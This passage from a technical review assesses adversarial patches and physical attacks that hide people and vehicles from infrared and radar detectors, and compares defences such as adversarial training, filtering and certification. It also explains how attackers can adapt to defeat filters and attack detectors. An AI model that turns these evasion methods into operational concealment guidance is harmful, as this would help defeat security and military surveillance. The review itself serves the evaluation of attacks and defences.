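Transfer between detectors is harder to judge. A pattern computed on YOLOv3 fooled DETR 14.30 percent of the time, but one computed on DETR fooled YOLOv3 72.22 percent of the time, more often than YOLOv3's own pattern did. The sample may explain this. The DETR pattern's rates against three other detectors are exactly 80, 85 and 90 percent, which would fit about 20 images, probably the few on which the pattern had already fooled DETR. Those images would be easy cases, so the rates would overstate how well the pattern transfers to people in general.

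The physical trial tested the patches only against YOLOv3, using 232 images of people wearing them at 4.8 to 8.4 m. The success rate was 100 percent up to 6 m and fell steadily to 85.29 percent at 8.4 m. Hu and colleagues report an overall rate of 92.59 percent, although the rates at the seven distances average about 95 percent.

This is far above the 62.42 percent that UPPA reached against the same detector on stored FLIR images. A real camera is unlikely to make an attack stronger. The stored images show many people in many places, while the trial used chosen distances and a small outdoor setting, so 62.42 percent is probably the better guide to how well one pattern would work on new people. As with AdvIB, the trial did not include ordinary cold patches of the same size. On stored images, a search that tried random layouts reached 55.41 percent.

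### Why the threshold matters

Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, argue that high success rates often depend on a lenient threshold for what counts as a missed detection. They retested an earlier patch designed for both visible and infrared cameras. It succeeded about 95 percent of the time when any confidence below 0.8 counted as a miss, but only 10 percent when the threshold was 0.6. In most cases, the patch slightly lowered the detector's confidence but did not hide the person. An operator worried about missing intruders would lower the threshold, which would restore most of the detections.

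One proposal is to report the attack's success rate at every confidence threshold, as a curve, together with average precision calculated from all detection boxes, including low-confidence ones. Many earlier papers drop boxes with confidence below 0.5 before calculating average precision, which exaggerates the attack's effect.

Attack success rate and average precision can give opposite results. Suppose a detector finds ten people, each with a confidence of 0.9, and has no false alarms above 0.3. An attack lowers all ten to 0.4. At a threshold of 0.5, the success rate is 100 percent, yet average precision stays at 100 percent because every real person still ranks above every false alarm. Setting the threshold to 0.35 would recover all ten. This probably explains some odd results in the AdvIB trial. With the person facing the camera at 3.8 m, the success rate was 100 percent, but average precision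 was still 58.7 percent.

Yong and colleagues' own attack also cuts a shape from heat-blocking material, but describes its outline as a sum of rotating terms:

F(t) = Σₖ cₖ · e^(ikt), with k running from −K to K.

As t goes from 0 to 2π, F(t) traces a closed curve. The terms with k = 1 and k = −1 give an ellipse, and higher terms add finer detail. To turn the curve into an image, the method calculates how many times the curve winds around each pixel, which is once for pixels inside a simple outline and zero times for pixels outside. This calculation has a gradient, so the attacker can use it to adjust the coefficients cₖ instead of searching by trial and error. The loss lowers the score of every box on the person, because a weaker box could still detect the person if only the strongest were suppressed.

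On stored images, the attack beat three earlier shape-based methods at every threshold. Average precision fell from 100 percent to about 21 with Faster R-CNN and 30 with RetinaNet, but only to 91 with YOLOv3. The test used about 120 pedestrians whom the detector had found with the highest confidence, which made the attacker's task harder than a random sample would.

In the physical trial, a person carrying the shape walked towards a camera, starting 45 m away and stopping at 15 m. The table lists the success rate against YOLOv3 at three thresholds.

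| Distance (m) | Threshold 0.1 (%) | Threshold 0.3 (%) | Threshold 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–45 | 10 | 92 | 100 |
| 25–35 | 11 | 60 | 88 |
| 15–25 | 4 | 16 | 31 |

With the usual detection threshold of 0.5, the attack looks almost perfect beyond 25 m, but at 0.1 the detector finds the person about nine times out of ten at any distance. Movement also affects the attack's success rate. With the person moving at 20 m, it was 98 percent at a threshold of 0.7, 74 percent at 0.5 and 12 percent at 0.3. The physical results do not include the number of false alarms at such low thresholds.

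Unlike UPPA, this attack worked better at longer distances. Yong and colleagues suggest this is because a nearby person appears in more detail. Distance alone doesn't explain the result, because the detector consistently found a second person without the patch in separate demonstrations at 20 to 40 m. But the trial results don't include detection rates for an unpatched person at each distance, so the table may combine the effect of the patch with the detector's loss of confidence at longer distances.

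### Changing emissivity instead of temperature

Lowering a surface's emissivity also makes it look colder to the camera. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect in a patch that can change its pattern. The patch has 24 cells whose emissivity is controlled electrically, so each can look warmer or colder without changing temperature. The two states differ by 2 to 3 °C in apparent temperature. Because low-emissivity surfaces also reflect their surroundings, the contrast should shrink when those surroundings are nearly as warm as the wearer.

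Each cell of the patch must be either light or dark, so the attack adjusts the probability that a cell is dark, which can vary smoothly, and then rounds it. The loss falls as the detector's internal features for the person become more like those of the background.

The abstract mixes simulated and physical results. The headline success rate of 95.59 percent comes from simulation on the researchers' own images, with the pattern fitted to each person's pose. The 60.51-point drop in average precision comes from a separate simulation on public images, where the success rate was 81.18 percent. The table below gives the physical results. Only the array could switch, as the fixed patches had a permanent pattern.

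| Physical patch | Indoors (%) | Vegetation (%) | City (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, general pattern | 94.45 | 82.42 | 52.78 |
| Fixed, pattern for vegetation | 93.26 | 91.18 | 31.03 |
| Fixed, pattern for cities | 93.68 | 68.57 | 80.43 |
| Switchable, pattern for vegetation | not given | 82.35 | 41.67 |
| Switchable, pattern for cities | not given | 68.63 | 56.25 |

Results from the fixed patches support the idea that the background matters. A pattern designed for vegetation succeeded 91.18 percent of the time among vegetation, but only 31.03 percent of the time in a city. The evidence for switching patterns is weaker. The array did about 14 points better with the right pattern than with the wrong one, but even then it did no better than the general fixed patch among vegetation, and only 3.5 points better in the city. One reason may be that the array has half as many cells as the fixed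 patches. In simulation, a grid as coarse as the array's lowered the success rate by about 7 points.

Chen and colleagues also claim in their abstract a success rate of up to 91.55 percent for dynamic patches outdoors. No result in the published tables matches this number, and the best for the switchable array is 82.35 percent. The 91.55 percent figure equals the fixed patch's average of 76.55 percent plus 15 points, the upper end of the improvement they report for switching, but the paper does not explain how they arrived at it. The array also does not sense its surroundings by itself, and they leave this to future work.

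Chen and colleagues did include useful controls. Without a patch, the detector found 98.7 percent of people at 2 to 8 m, so the indoor misses were not simply the detector's own errors. A random patch succeeded only 5.43 percent of the time on stored images, and a plain black square of the same size did about 41 points worse than the computed pattern, so the arrangement clearly matters for AdvDyn, unlike for AdvIB.

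### Which results can be compared

The physical trials differ in almost every respect that affects the success rate. The table lists their main conditions. For AdvDyn, it covers only the general fixed patch.

| Attack | Detector | Distance (m) | Threshold | Physical success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulating patch (2023) | YOLOv3 | 4 and 6 | 0.5 | 76.70–94.67 |
| AdvIB | YOLOv3 | 3.8–8.6 | not given | 40.8–100 |
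| AdvIG, single shapes | YOLOv3 | 2–6 | 0.5 | 33.8–100 |
| UPPA | YOLOv3 | 4.8–8.4 | 0.5 | 85.29–100 |
| Fourier shape | YOLOv3 | 15–45 | 0.5 | 31–100 |
| AdvDyn, indoors | YOLOv5 | 2–8 | 0.3 | 94.45 |

UPPA's 92.59 percent and AdvDyn's 94.45 percent cannot be ranked. AdvDyn had to push the detector's confidence below 0.3 and UPPA only below 0.5, but UPPA's trial was outdoors and the two used different detectors. Neither figure can be compared with the Fourier shape's 31 percent, which was measured at two to three times the distance. The papers also count images or video frames, not people, so the rates show little about how well an attack would work on someone with a different build or different clothes.

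Results for the same attack vary widely when other researchers repeat it. HotCold Block, an earlier attack with hot and cold patches, had a physical success rate of 64.8 percent in the AdvIB paper and 51.6 percent in *Adversarial Infrared Geometry*. Wei and colleagues' insulating patch succeeded 93.6 percent of the time in their own test on stored images, but only 23.66 percent when Chen and colleagues reran it against YOLOv5. That gap may come partly from the newer detector and partly from the rerun, since researchers have little reason to tune a rival's method as carefully as their own.

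The digital results for AdvIB, AdvIG and UPPA come closest to a fair comparison. All three used pedestrians selected from the FLIR images and a version of YOLOv3 with an average precision of 90.7 percent. AdvIB succeeded 49.2 percent of the time, UPPA 62.42 percent, and AdvIG between 86.8 and 100 percent depending on the shape. The comparison is still not fully fair, because UPPA had to use one pattern for all pedestrians while AdvIB and AdvIG fitted theirs to each image, and the attacks covered different amounts of the body.

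The choice of detector may matter more than the choice of attack. Nearly all the physical results depend on YOLOv3, which dates from 2018. In simulation, AdvDyn's pattern succeeded 81.18 percent of the time against YOLOv5 but only 23.95 percent against the newer YOLOv8. Yong and colleagues did fool YOLOv8 on stored images, however, using shapes computed against it.

### From nearby pedestrians to vehicles seen from above

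These trials show that covering or cooling part of a warm object can hide it from a detector that uses a real camera. How far this carries over to aircraft and satellites depends mainly on how many pixels the target fills.

AdvIB, AdvIG and UPPA trained their detectors only on people at least 120 pixels tall. Hu and colleagues explain in the UPPA paper that much smaller targets would make training and evaluation unstable. The FLIR camera has a 45-degree field of view spread over 640 pixels, so each pixel covers about 1.2 mm for every metre of distance. A person 1.7 m tall is therefore 120 pixels tall at roughly 11 or 12 m. This cutoff excludes the small, distant targets that matter most in aerial surveillance.

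If the same camera were on an aircraft 1,000 m away, each pixel would cover 1.2 m at the target, so a vehicle 6 m long would span about five pixels. Each cell of AdvDyn's pattern would have to be over a metre wide to show up at all, which would make the six-by-four array larger than the vehicle. A longer lens would restore the detail. In the video that van Lier and colleagues used, a detector could find vehicles several kilometres away. Distance itself is therefore not the limit, but a test at one resolution is weak evidence of how a pattern would perform at another.

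Wei and colleagues offer the most direct evidence on vehicles. They put an insulating patch on a real vehicle, filmed it from different angles and distances, and ran a detector designed for aerial images on the footage. The detector missed the vehicle in 696 of 750 frames (92.8 percent), but found an unaltered vehicle in the example they show. This makes it plausible that a patch could hide a vehicle from a low-flying drone with a sharp image. But they tested the patch in only one video, and they do not give the camera's height. Zhu and others also designed infrared stickers for cars in 2024.

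Results on pedestrians don't predict which pattern would work on a vehicle. In digital tests against six vehicle detectors, *Adversarial Infrared Geometry* found that ellipses, the most effective shape on people, were the least effective on vehicles, with an average success rate of 50.4 percent, compared with 82.2 percent for triangles and 77.4 percent for lines. A vehicle's heat also changes more than a person's, since the engine may be running or cold and the sun may have warmed the bodywork.

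If each pixel of a satellite image covers 10 m of ground, a whole vehicle fits inside one pixel and the pattern on it blurs away. Covering 12 percent of a uniformly warm vehicle with something that looks as cold as the ground would lower its contrast by about 12 percent, whatever the shape of the cover. Hiding the vehicle would require covering most of its warm surface, which is ordinary thermal camouflage and works equally well against software without a neural network.

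## Experiments with defences

The main defence in radar and infrared research is adversarial training, in which the network learns to resist attacks by training on attacked images. Other defences clean the image before recognition, check for signs of an attack, or prove that changes below a certain size can't alter the network's answer.

### Adversarial training and its costs

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to lower the loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the loss that remains after an attacker has changed each image in the most harmful way allowed:

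minimise over θ: the average over all (x, y) of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and nobody can solve it exactly for a large network. The training program therefore approximates it with a few steps of PGD and updates the weights on the attacked image. It then computes new attacks, because the old ones were computed for the previous weights. Liu and colleagues trained small-target detectors with the same nested structure, but against ordinary noise and blur.

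Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. Training with ten steps requires eleven of these pairs of passes per image instead of one, so it takes roughly eleven times as long. Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) train with ten steps in *ARMOR*, a study of radar recognition on limited hardware. They add that the harder task often calls for a wider or deeper network, which is also slower in use.

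Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Goodwin and colleagues explain that a network trained only for accuracy learns an intricate boundary between the classes in order to classify the hardest images correctly. Those images lie close to the boundary, where a small perturbation changes the classification. Adversarial training requires a margin around every image, which smooths the boundary but causes the network to misclassify some of the hard images.

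Researchers have to recompute the attack on the retrained network to test adversarial training fairly. Reusing images made to attack the original network only tests whether the attack transfers, and many attacks transfer poorly even between undefended networks. Because adversarial training adds no separate component, a white-box attack on the finished network already takes the defence into account. But an attacker could also adapt by searching for longer, making larger changes or switching to a kind of attack that the training left out.

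### Training on scatterers and on pixel changes

*Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* shows how much the choice of training attack matters. The researchers trained three versions of AConvNet, the small radar network: one normally, one on PGD attacks, and one on SMGAA attacks, which add a few computed scatterers to the image. PGD could change each pixel by at most 4 grey levels out of 255. To save time, the researchers shortened SMGAA during training to one starting arrangement instead of 100, and 20 rounds instead of up to 90. The table gives each version's accuracy on MSTAR.

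| Test images | Ordinary training (%) | Trained on SMGAA (%) | Trained on PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.1 | 97.4 | 96.5 |
| One scatterer | 39.6 | 80.8 | 39.3 |
| Two scatterers | 17.6 | 62.5 | 19.3 |
| Three scatterers | 8.1 | 46.3 | 10.9 |
| PGD | 41.9 | 13.4 | 86.5 |

Training on either attack protected the network against that attack and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than two points. Training on PGD gave almost no protection against scatterers, and training on scatterers made the network much more vulnerable to PGD than it had been without a defence. This may be because the network learned to rely less on bright spots and more on faint detail, which PGD can easily change. The researchers did not test this explanation.

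Even the network trained on scatterers misclassified more than half the images when three scatterers were present. Its confidence in the wrong label fell only from 91.0 to 80.7 percent, so an operator could not have identified the errors by looking for low-confidence answers.

The researchers don't state whether they recomputed the attacks for each defended network. The PGD results suggest they did, since perturbations computed on the ordinary network would be unlikely to fool a defended network more often than the ordinary one. The comparison does not include scatterers brighter than those used in training, although a half-decibel increase in brightness had greatly strengthened the attack on undefended networks. Training on PGD also does not protect against every digital attack, as the warp designed by Zhang, Qin and colleagues fooled a ResNet trained this way more often than not.

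### Radar physics in the training

In 2018, Goodwin and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory made an early attempt to use physics to make radar recognition more robust. A radar echo changes a great deal with the target's orientation, so they trained a network to estimate orientation and shape together, hoping it would learn features tied to the object's structure. They trained a second version to produce similar features for targets of the same class, size and orientation. They trained a third on FGSM attacks that altered the received signal before the software formed an image.

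They tested the networks on their 715 simulated shapes and measured robustness by the smallest change that altered the answer, as a share of the image's magnitude. Estimating orientation raised this share from 0.0201 ± 0.0011 for the basic network to 0.0209 ± 0.0006. These ranges overlap, so the gain could be due to chance. Combining the signal attacks with the similarity training gave the best result, 0.0224 ± 0.0026, but this range also overlaps with the basic network's. Training on the signal attacks alone lowered accuracy from 89.6 to 87.1 percent.

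They searched for the smallest change separately on each trained network, so the test took the defence into account. However, the search altered pixels in the finished image, while the training had altered the received signal. The small gain therefore doesn't show how well the network would resist the kind of attack it was trained on.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *FACTUAL*, consider physical plausibility when choosing training attacks. They make two attacked versions of every MSTAR training image. One has a PGD perturbation of up to 8 grey levels across the whole image. The other has three scatterers placed only on the vehicle, using the On-Target Scatterer Attack that Ye and colleagues had developed. The clean and attacked versions together total 81,000 training images.

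Training has two stages. In the first, called contrastive pre-training, the network turns each image i into a list of features hᵢ and learns to place images of the same vehicle type close together. The loss for one image is

Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) · Σₚ log[exp(hᵢ·hₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(hᵢ·hₐ/τ)].

Here P(i) is the set of other images with the same label as image i, p runs over that set, a runs over all images except i, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. Suppose an image of a T-72 is compared with two others, an attacked T-72 and a clean truck, with τ at 0.5. If its similarity is 0.9 to the attacked tank and 0.1 to the truck, the loss is about 0.18. If the attack has reversed the two similarities, the loss is about 1.78, and training pulls the attacked tank back towards the clean one.

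In the second stage, the researchers add a simple classifier and train the whole network to identify the vehicles. Earlier contrastive methods for radar did not use labels during pre-training, so they pulled together only versions of the same image and could push apart two images of the same tank.

The table compares FACTUAL with results that Wang and colleagues took from an earlier benchmark on MSTAR.

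| Method | Network | Accuracy without attack (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | ResNet-18 | 60.47 | 60.47 |
| RoCL | ResNet-18 | 92.43 | 80.73 |
| ACL | ResNet-18 | 95.34 | 34.43 |
| UACL | ResNet-18 | 95.09 | 80.92 |
| FACTUAL | ResNet-50 | 99.7 | 89.6 |

FACTUAL has the best score in both columns, but it uses a larger network than the others. The result for plain adversarial training looks odd because the accuracy stays exactly the same under attack, which suggests either failed training or an error in the table. In the SMGAA experiments, PGD training lowered AConvNet's accuracy by less than two points. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much contrastive pre-training adds to well-executed adversarial training.

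On a test set with both kinds of attack, FACTUAL was 94.4 percent accurate, compared with 44.5 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues do not break these averages down by attack. If the averages weight both attacks equally and PGD had the same settings as in the other test, FACTUAL was about 99 percent accurate on images with scatterers on the vehicle. That could reflect a strong defence or a weak attack. With equal weighting, the ordinary network's result would be consistent with PGD fooling it on every image and the scatterers fooling it on only 11 percent. The scatterer attack may have been weak because its search ran for only ten rounds, and because a network that relies on the background would be hard to fool by changing only the vehicle.

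Wang and colleagues suggest that training on two very different attacks could help against unfamiliar ones. But their definition of robust accuracy covers only the types of attack used in training, and the "unseen" samples in their tests are new images with those same types of attack. They did not test scatterers on the ground beside the vehicle, warps, or attackers who change method after learning about the defence.

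### Robust networks on small satellites

A satellite has little power and memory to spare for the larger networks that adversarial training favours. ARMOR starts with a network trained on PGD and shrinks it to fit a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. The program removes whole channels, the groups of calculations that each respond to one kind of pattern. For every channel it computes

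priority = predicted saving in hardware cost / (importance of the channel + a tiny constant),

and it removes the channel with the highest priority first. The saving can be in processing time, memory or number of calculations. The importance score estimates how much the network depends on the channel. After the cuts, the researchers retrain the network on attacked images for ten more rounds and store most of its weights as 8-bit integers, which take a quarter of the space.

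| Network | Accuracy under PGD before (%) | Accuracy under PGD after (%) | Size before (MB) | Size after (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 75.71 | 73.77 | 1.96 | 0.54 |
| AlexNet | 75.42 | 73.11 | 228.12 | 12.50 |
| Two-Stream | 83.79 | 82.47 | 1.01 | 0.18 |

In the MSTAR experiments, accuracy on clean images changed by less than one point in each case. AlexNet became 18 times smaller and lost 2.3 points of accuracy under attack. It was by far the largest of the three networks, but the smallest, Two-Stream, was the most robust, so good design can matter more than size.

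On a chip comparable to those made for use in space, the researchers cut AlexNet's processing time from 2.55 to 0.49 milliseconds per image. The faster version's accuracy under attack was 71.59 percent, down from 74.72 percent. When they removed channels by importance alone, without considering the estimated load on the hardware, the networks were generally less robust at the same speed.

A second test, on radar images of ships, provides weaker evidence of robustness because the networks were trained on only 500 images of five types of ship and were 45 to 55 percent accurate before any attack or compression.

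Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested the networks with a white-box PGD attack of 20 steps, twice as many as in training. This is a more demanding test than the seven steps Wang and colleagues describe for FACTUAL, and may explain part of FACTUAL's higher score. But the attack was limited to 8 grey levels, as in training, and the evaluation included no scatterers or other physical attacks. In the SMGAA experiments, PGD training hardly helped against scatterers, so ARMOR's scores are a poor guide to how these networks would handle reflectors on the ground.

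### Using the order of temperatures in infrared images

*Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (KGAT), published in March 2026, is based on the observation that grey levels in thermal images vary with the weather and time of day, but their relative order is often stable. If cars are usually brighter than people in one camera's images, they tend to be brighter at both midday and dusk, even though the appearance of both changes.

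The KGAT researchers model the average grey level of class k in an image as

Gₖ = average of F(radiation from k) + average error.

F stands for the camera and its image processing, which show stronger radiation as a brighter grey. The error includes noise and any attack. Two classes stay in the same order as long as their errors differ by less than the gap between the classes' true grey levels.

During training, the program ranks the classes in each image by average grey level inside the correct boxes, then ranks them again using the boxes that the detector predicts. It compares the two rankings with the Spearman correlation,

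ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ dₖ² / (K(K² − 1)),

where K is the number of items ranked and dₖ is the difference between the two ranks of item k. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. If a detector swaps two neighbours in a list of four, ρ is 0.8.

A correlation of ranks has no useful gradient, so the program can't minimise it directly. It uses ρ to decide how much each image counts in the ordinary detection loss:

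total loss = average of w_ρ · w_S · L_detection, with w_ρ = 1 − log(0.5ρ + 1).

With natural logarithms, w_ρ is about 0.59 for an image with the right order and 1.69 for one with the order reversed, so training puts nearly three times as much weight on the second image.

The other factor, w_S, gives more weight to images whose classes have a stable order across the whole dataset. If one class is brighter than another in 90 of 100 images, the stability of their order is |0.9 − 0.1| = 0.8. w_S only ranges from about 0.95 to 1.06. In a test with YOLOv8 under a PGD attack, the two factors together added 8.6 points, 6.8 of them from the order weight.

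The researchers combined KGAT with existing adversarial training methods for detectors. One of these, SALC, also changes the detector's design. The table gives mean average precision (mAP) for YOLOv8 on M3FD, a set of 4,200 infrared street scenes with six object classes.

| Training | No attack (%) | PGD (%) | DAG (%) | Gaussian noise (%) | Blur (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.6 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 51.7 | 57.3 |
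| SALC | 71.2 | 61.3 | 60.1 | 51.2 | 43.9 |
| SALC with KGAT | 73.9 | 69.9 | 71.2 | 60.7 | 52.4 |

PGD here alternates between attacking the labels and attacking the boxes, with a limit of 8 grey levels. DAG is a digital attack that the training did not use. KGAT improved on SALC in every column and recovered some of the accuracy that SALC lost on clean images. The KGAT detector still scored 7.7 points below the ordinarily trained detector on clean images and about 5 points below it on blurred ones. An operator who seldom expects an attack but often has blurred images might prefer the undefended detector.

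The gain depends heavily on the detector. With SSD, an older design, KGAT raised SALC's score under the same PGD attack by only 0.8 points, and it slightly lowered the score of another training method for SSD. Gains were also smaller on a dataset of mostly pedestrians, which the researchers attribute to there being fewer classes to rank.

It is unclear how much of KGAT's benefit comes from thermal physics. When the detector draws bad boxes on an image, the temperature order tends to be wrong too, so the method may work partly by giving extra weight to difficult images. KGAT outperformed CWAT, which weights the loss by class without thermal information, but a closer control would weight each image by its detection loss alone. KGAT affects only training, so the finished detector does not check the order of temperatures.

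The most relevant test for physical attacks applied the insulating patch of Wei and colleagues to stored pedestrian images. The patch still hid the pedestrian from the KGAT detector in 65.63 percent of cases, compared with about 71.4 percent for SALC. An insulating patch makes part of a warm body look cold, so it can change the order that KGAT relies on. KGAT's developers expect it to help less where hot objects cover much of the scene or extreme weather alters the order.

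The detector trained with SALC and KGAT also needs testing against stronger digital attacks. Its score fell only from 73.9 to 67.1 percent under the most effective digital attack in the comparison, while ARMOR's uncompressed networks lost 11 to 22 points under an attack with the same limit, although classifiers and detectors are not directly comparable. The PGD attacks ran for ten steps, and the researchers chose which saved version of each detector to test partly by its score under one of those attacks. Longer attacks with several random starts would show whether the detector is as robust as it appears.

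### Cleaning the image first

A defender can also try to remove the attack from the input without changing the recognition network. The simplest method is a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours. The SMGAA paper tests one on attacked radar images, and the table gives the average fooling rates over the paper's eight networks.

| Attack | Without filter (%) | With median filter (%) |
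|---|---|---|
| PGD on all pixels | 53.8 | 7.6 |
| PGD on a few pixels | 80.4 | 0.2 |
| SMGAA, three scatterers | 87.2 | 62.7 |
| Speckle-variant attack | 85.6 | 77.0 |

The median filter makes the first two attacks largely ineffective, but the speckle-variant attack, which blurs its gradient before each step, remains almost as effective as before. Testing only the first two would therefore overstate the filter's value. The filter itself does almost no harm, at least on these easily recognised images, since the networks got only 0.2 percent of the images in the second row wrong. None of these attacks was optimised against the filter. An attacker who knew that the defender uses a filter h would maximise L(f(h(x + δ)), y), which would favour changes that survive filtering.

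Newer defences that clean the input use diffusion models, image generators that learn to turn noise into realistic pictures. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes the best-known method, DiffPure, which adds noise to the input and then removes it, making the image more like a natural one. The noise has to be strong enough to mask the attack but weak enough to leave the object recognisable.

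Early attacks on diffusion-based cleaners had little success on ordinary images. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), they failed because the gradient became too small or too large as it passed back through the many denoising steps, the calculation took too much memory, and the noise was different every time. An attack designed to overcome these obstacles then succeeded. *Iterative Window Mean Filter* (2024) notes that diffusion-based cleaners often do poorly against attacks adapted to them, as do earlier cleaners based on other generators.

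A simpler example shows how a defence can block an attack's calculation without making the network any safer. Suppose the defender rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 grey levels. A very small change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move. Images that fool the network still exist. An attacker can ignore the rounding when computing the gradient, which gives PGD a useful direction again, and apply it only when checking the result. If a defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs, much as physical attackers average over poses and distances.

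Radar and infrared images pose their own problems for such cleaners. A diffusion model trained on photographs would remove speckle as noise, so a radar version would have to be trained on radar images, and MSTAR covers only ten vehicles. In infrared warning images, a cleaner that makes everything look more like typical sky or sea could erase a real target nine pixels in size. The filter that Yu and colleagues trained for small infrared targets gave encouraging results, but their attack was generated using a separate classifier and could not adapt to the filter.

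The KGAT paper's review of earlier work includes two defences against adversarial patches. DIFFender (2024) uses a diffusion model to locate the adversarial region in an infrared image and restore only that area. Patch-based Occlusion-Aware Detection (2024) trains the detector on images with random patches so that it learns to recognise partly hidden objects.

Restoring a patched area means guessing what lies beneath it. A model can plausibly fill in the missing warmth if most of a pedestrian is still visible, but if a cold cover hides most of the object, it may infer from the surroundings that nothing was there. An attacker who knows about the repair could also choose a patch that the locating step misses, perhaps one that resembles a bag or a fold of clothing. A meaningful test would therefore let the attacker optimise the patch against the locating, restoring and detecting steps together.

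### Detecting attacked images

A defender may only need to know that an image is suspicious, so that a person can check it. A detector of attacks is a second classifier that gives an image a score D(x), which is high when it finds signs of tampering. An attacker who knows about it can try to fool both networks at once by solving

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) − λ · D(x + δ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i,

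where λ sets how much weight to give to staying unnoticed. The second network is open to the same kind of attack as the first. *Iterative Window Mean Filter* concludes that such detectors have limited effect against varied attacks and that attackers can counter them. The added condition does narrow the attacker's choices, so a detector might still force a larger or less reliable change.

False alarms may be the greater obstacle in surveillance, because attacks are rare. If one image in 10,000 contains an attack, a detector that catches 95 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of normal images would flag about 100 normal images for every attack it caught. Physical attacks make detection even harder, because a corner reflector produces a genuine radar echo and only its location is unusual.

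### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the network's answer for a particular image. The proof covers all attacks within that limit, including ones nobody has invented yet, so it doesn't depend on how hard the testers tried. The answer can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the answer is both correct and certified.

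One common method, randomised smoothing, classifies many copies of the image with different random noise and takes the most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share p of all possible noisy copies would give that answer, with p above one half, then no change with a Euclidean length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The defender can only estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability, such as 99.9 percent.

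If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, then R is about 0.58. For a radar image of 88 by 88 pixels, that covers a change of up to 1.7 grey levels out of 255 at every pixel, far below the 8 levels that many studies allow. It does not cover a reflector that brightens nine pixels by half the full range, because that change has a length of 1.5. More noise would extend the guarantee but make the vehicle harder to recognise. The method is also slow, since 1,000 noisy copies would take about half a second at ARMOR's best speed on the smaller chip, 0.49 milliseconds per image.

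Other certificates allow any change inside a small area, which suits patches better. In one method, the network classifies many narrow strips of the image separately, and the votes are counted. If the image is 88 pixels wide and a 10-pixel-wide strip starts at every column, wrapping around at the edge, a patch 6 pixels wide can touch at most 15 of the 88 strips. Each of those votes could move from the leading answer to the runner-up, shrinking the lead by 2, so the patch could reduce the lead by at most 30. If "T-72" has 62 votes and the next answer has 20, the lead is 42 and the patch cannot change the answer.

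The assumption behind this proof fails for radar in two ways. A strong reflector produces streaks well beyond its position, and software that rescales each image to its brightest pixel dims the whole vehicle when a brighter object appears. A patch certificate for radar would need to use a fixed brightness scale and account for the streaks.

In infrared, the size of the target limits what a certificate against patches can guarantee. A certificate can work for patches on a nearby pedestrian because enough of the person remains visible around the patch. If a distant target covers only nine pixels, a certificate for patches of that size would have to hold against an attacker who replaces the whole target with background, and no detector could distinguish the result from an empty image.

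## Operational assessments of whether the attacks are practical

RAND's operational feasibility study, by Zhang and colleagues, is the fullest sceptical assessment of these attacks. RAND published it on 12 December 2022, before SAIPAS and most of the infrared camera trials. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies, because the attacker has to know a great deal about the target system, has few workable ways to deliver the attack, and can often get the same effect by simpler means.

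The study's scenario is a near-future conflict in which one side, Blue, is searching for a valuable asset that belongs to the other, Red. Blue has ordinary cameras, synthetic aperture radar (SAR) and intercepted communications. Its staff can examine only a small part of the data, so software searches each source, a fusion system combines the results, and people check the resulting detections. Red wants the software to miss the asset.

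The conclusion does not cover decoys or false alarms, which Zhang and colleagues left to future work because of limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference. They also excluded attacks through Blue's computer networks, although they describe these as a large attack surface, and did not test thermal cameras. Later assessments put more weight on cyber attacks. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, probably most, adversarial attacks. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), which cites the RAND study, describes cyber attacks on AI systems as often more practical than mathematical ones if the attacker has access.

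### How much the attacker needs to know

In RAND's test with everyday colour photographs, an attack cut a small network's accuracy from 73 percent to between 8 and 18 percent, depending on what the attacker knew.

| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| The trained network itself | 8 |
| Its design and training data | 10 |
| Its design only | 15 |
| Its training data only | 16 |
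| Neither | 18 |

These figures fit poorly with the argument that attacks require too much knowledge, because the least informed attacker did only 10 percentage points less damage than the best informed one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the photographs may be so alike that any substitute network resembles the target. Radar images are harder to obtain. In the 2024 experiments by Peng and others, an attacker who had only simulated radar images was about half as successful as one with measured images, until the researchers improved the substitute network. Lack of data is therefore an obstacle, but an attacker may be able to overcome much of it.

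RAND also tested two ways to make stolen knowledge less useful. In the first, Blue would divide its training data among several networks, use one, and replace it with another if Red stole it. But three networks each trained on a third of the data were 10 to 12 percent accurate under the black-box attack, compared with 18 percent for one network trained on all the data. The second method shuffled the pixels of every image in a way that Red would find hard to copy. This made the attacks much less effective, but it lowered the network's accuracy by 20 percent.

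### Printed patches seen from a drone

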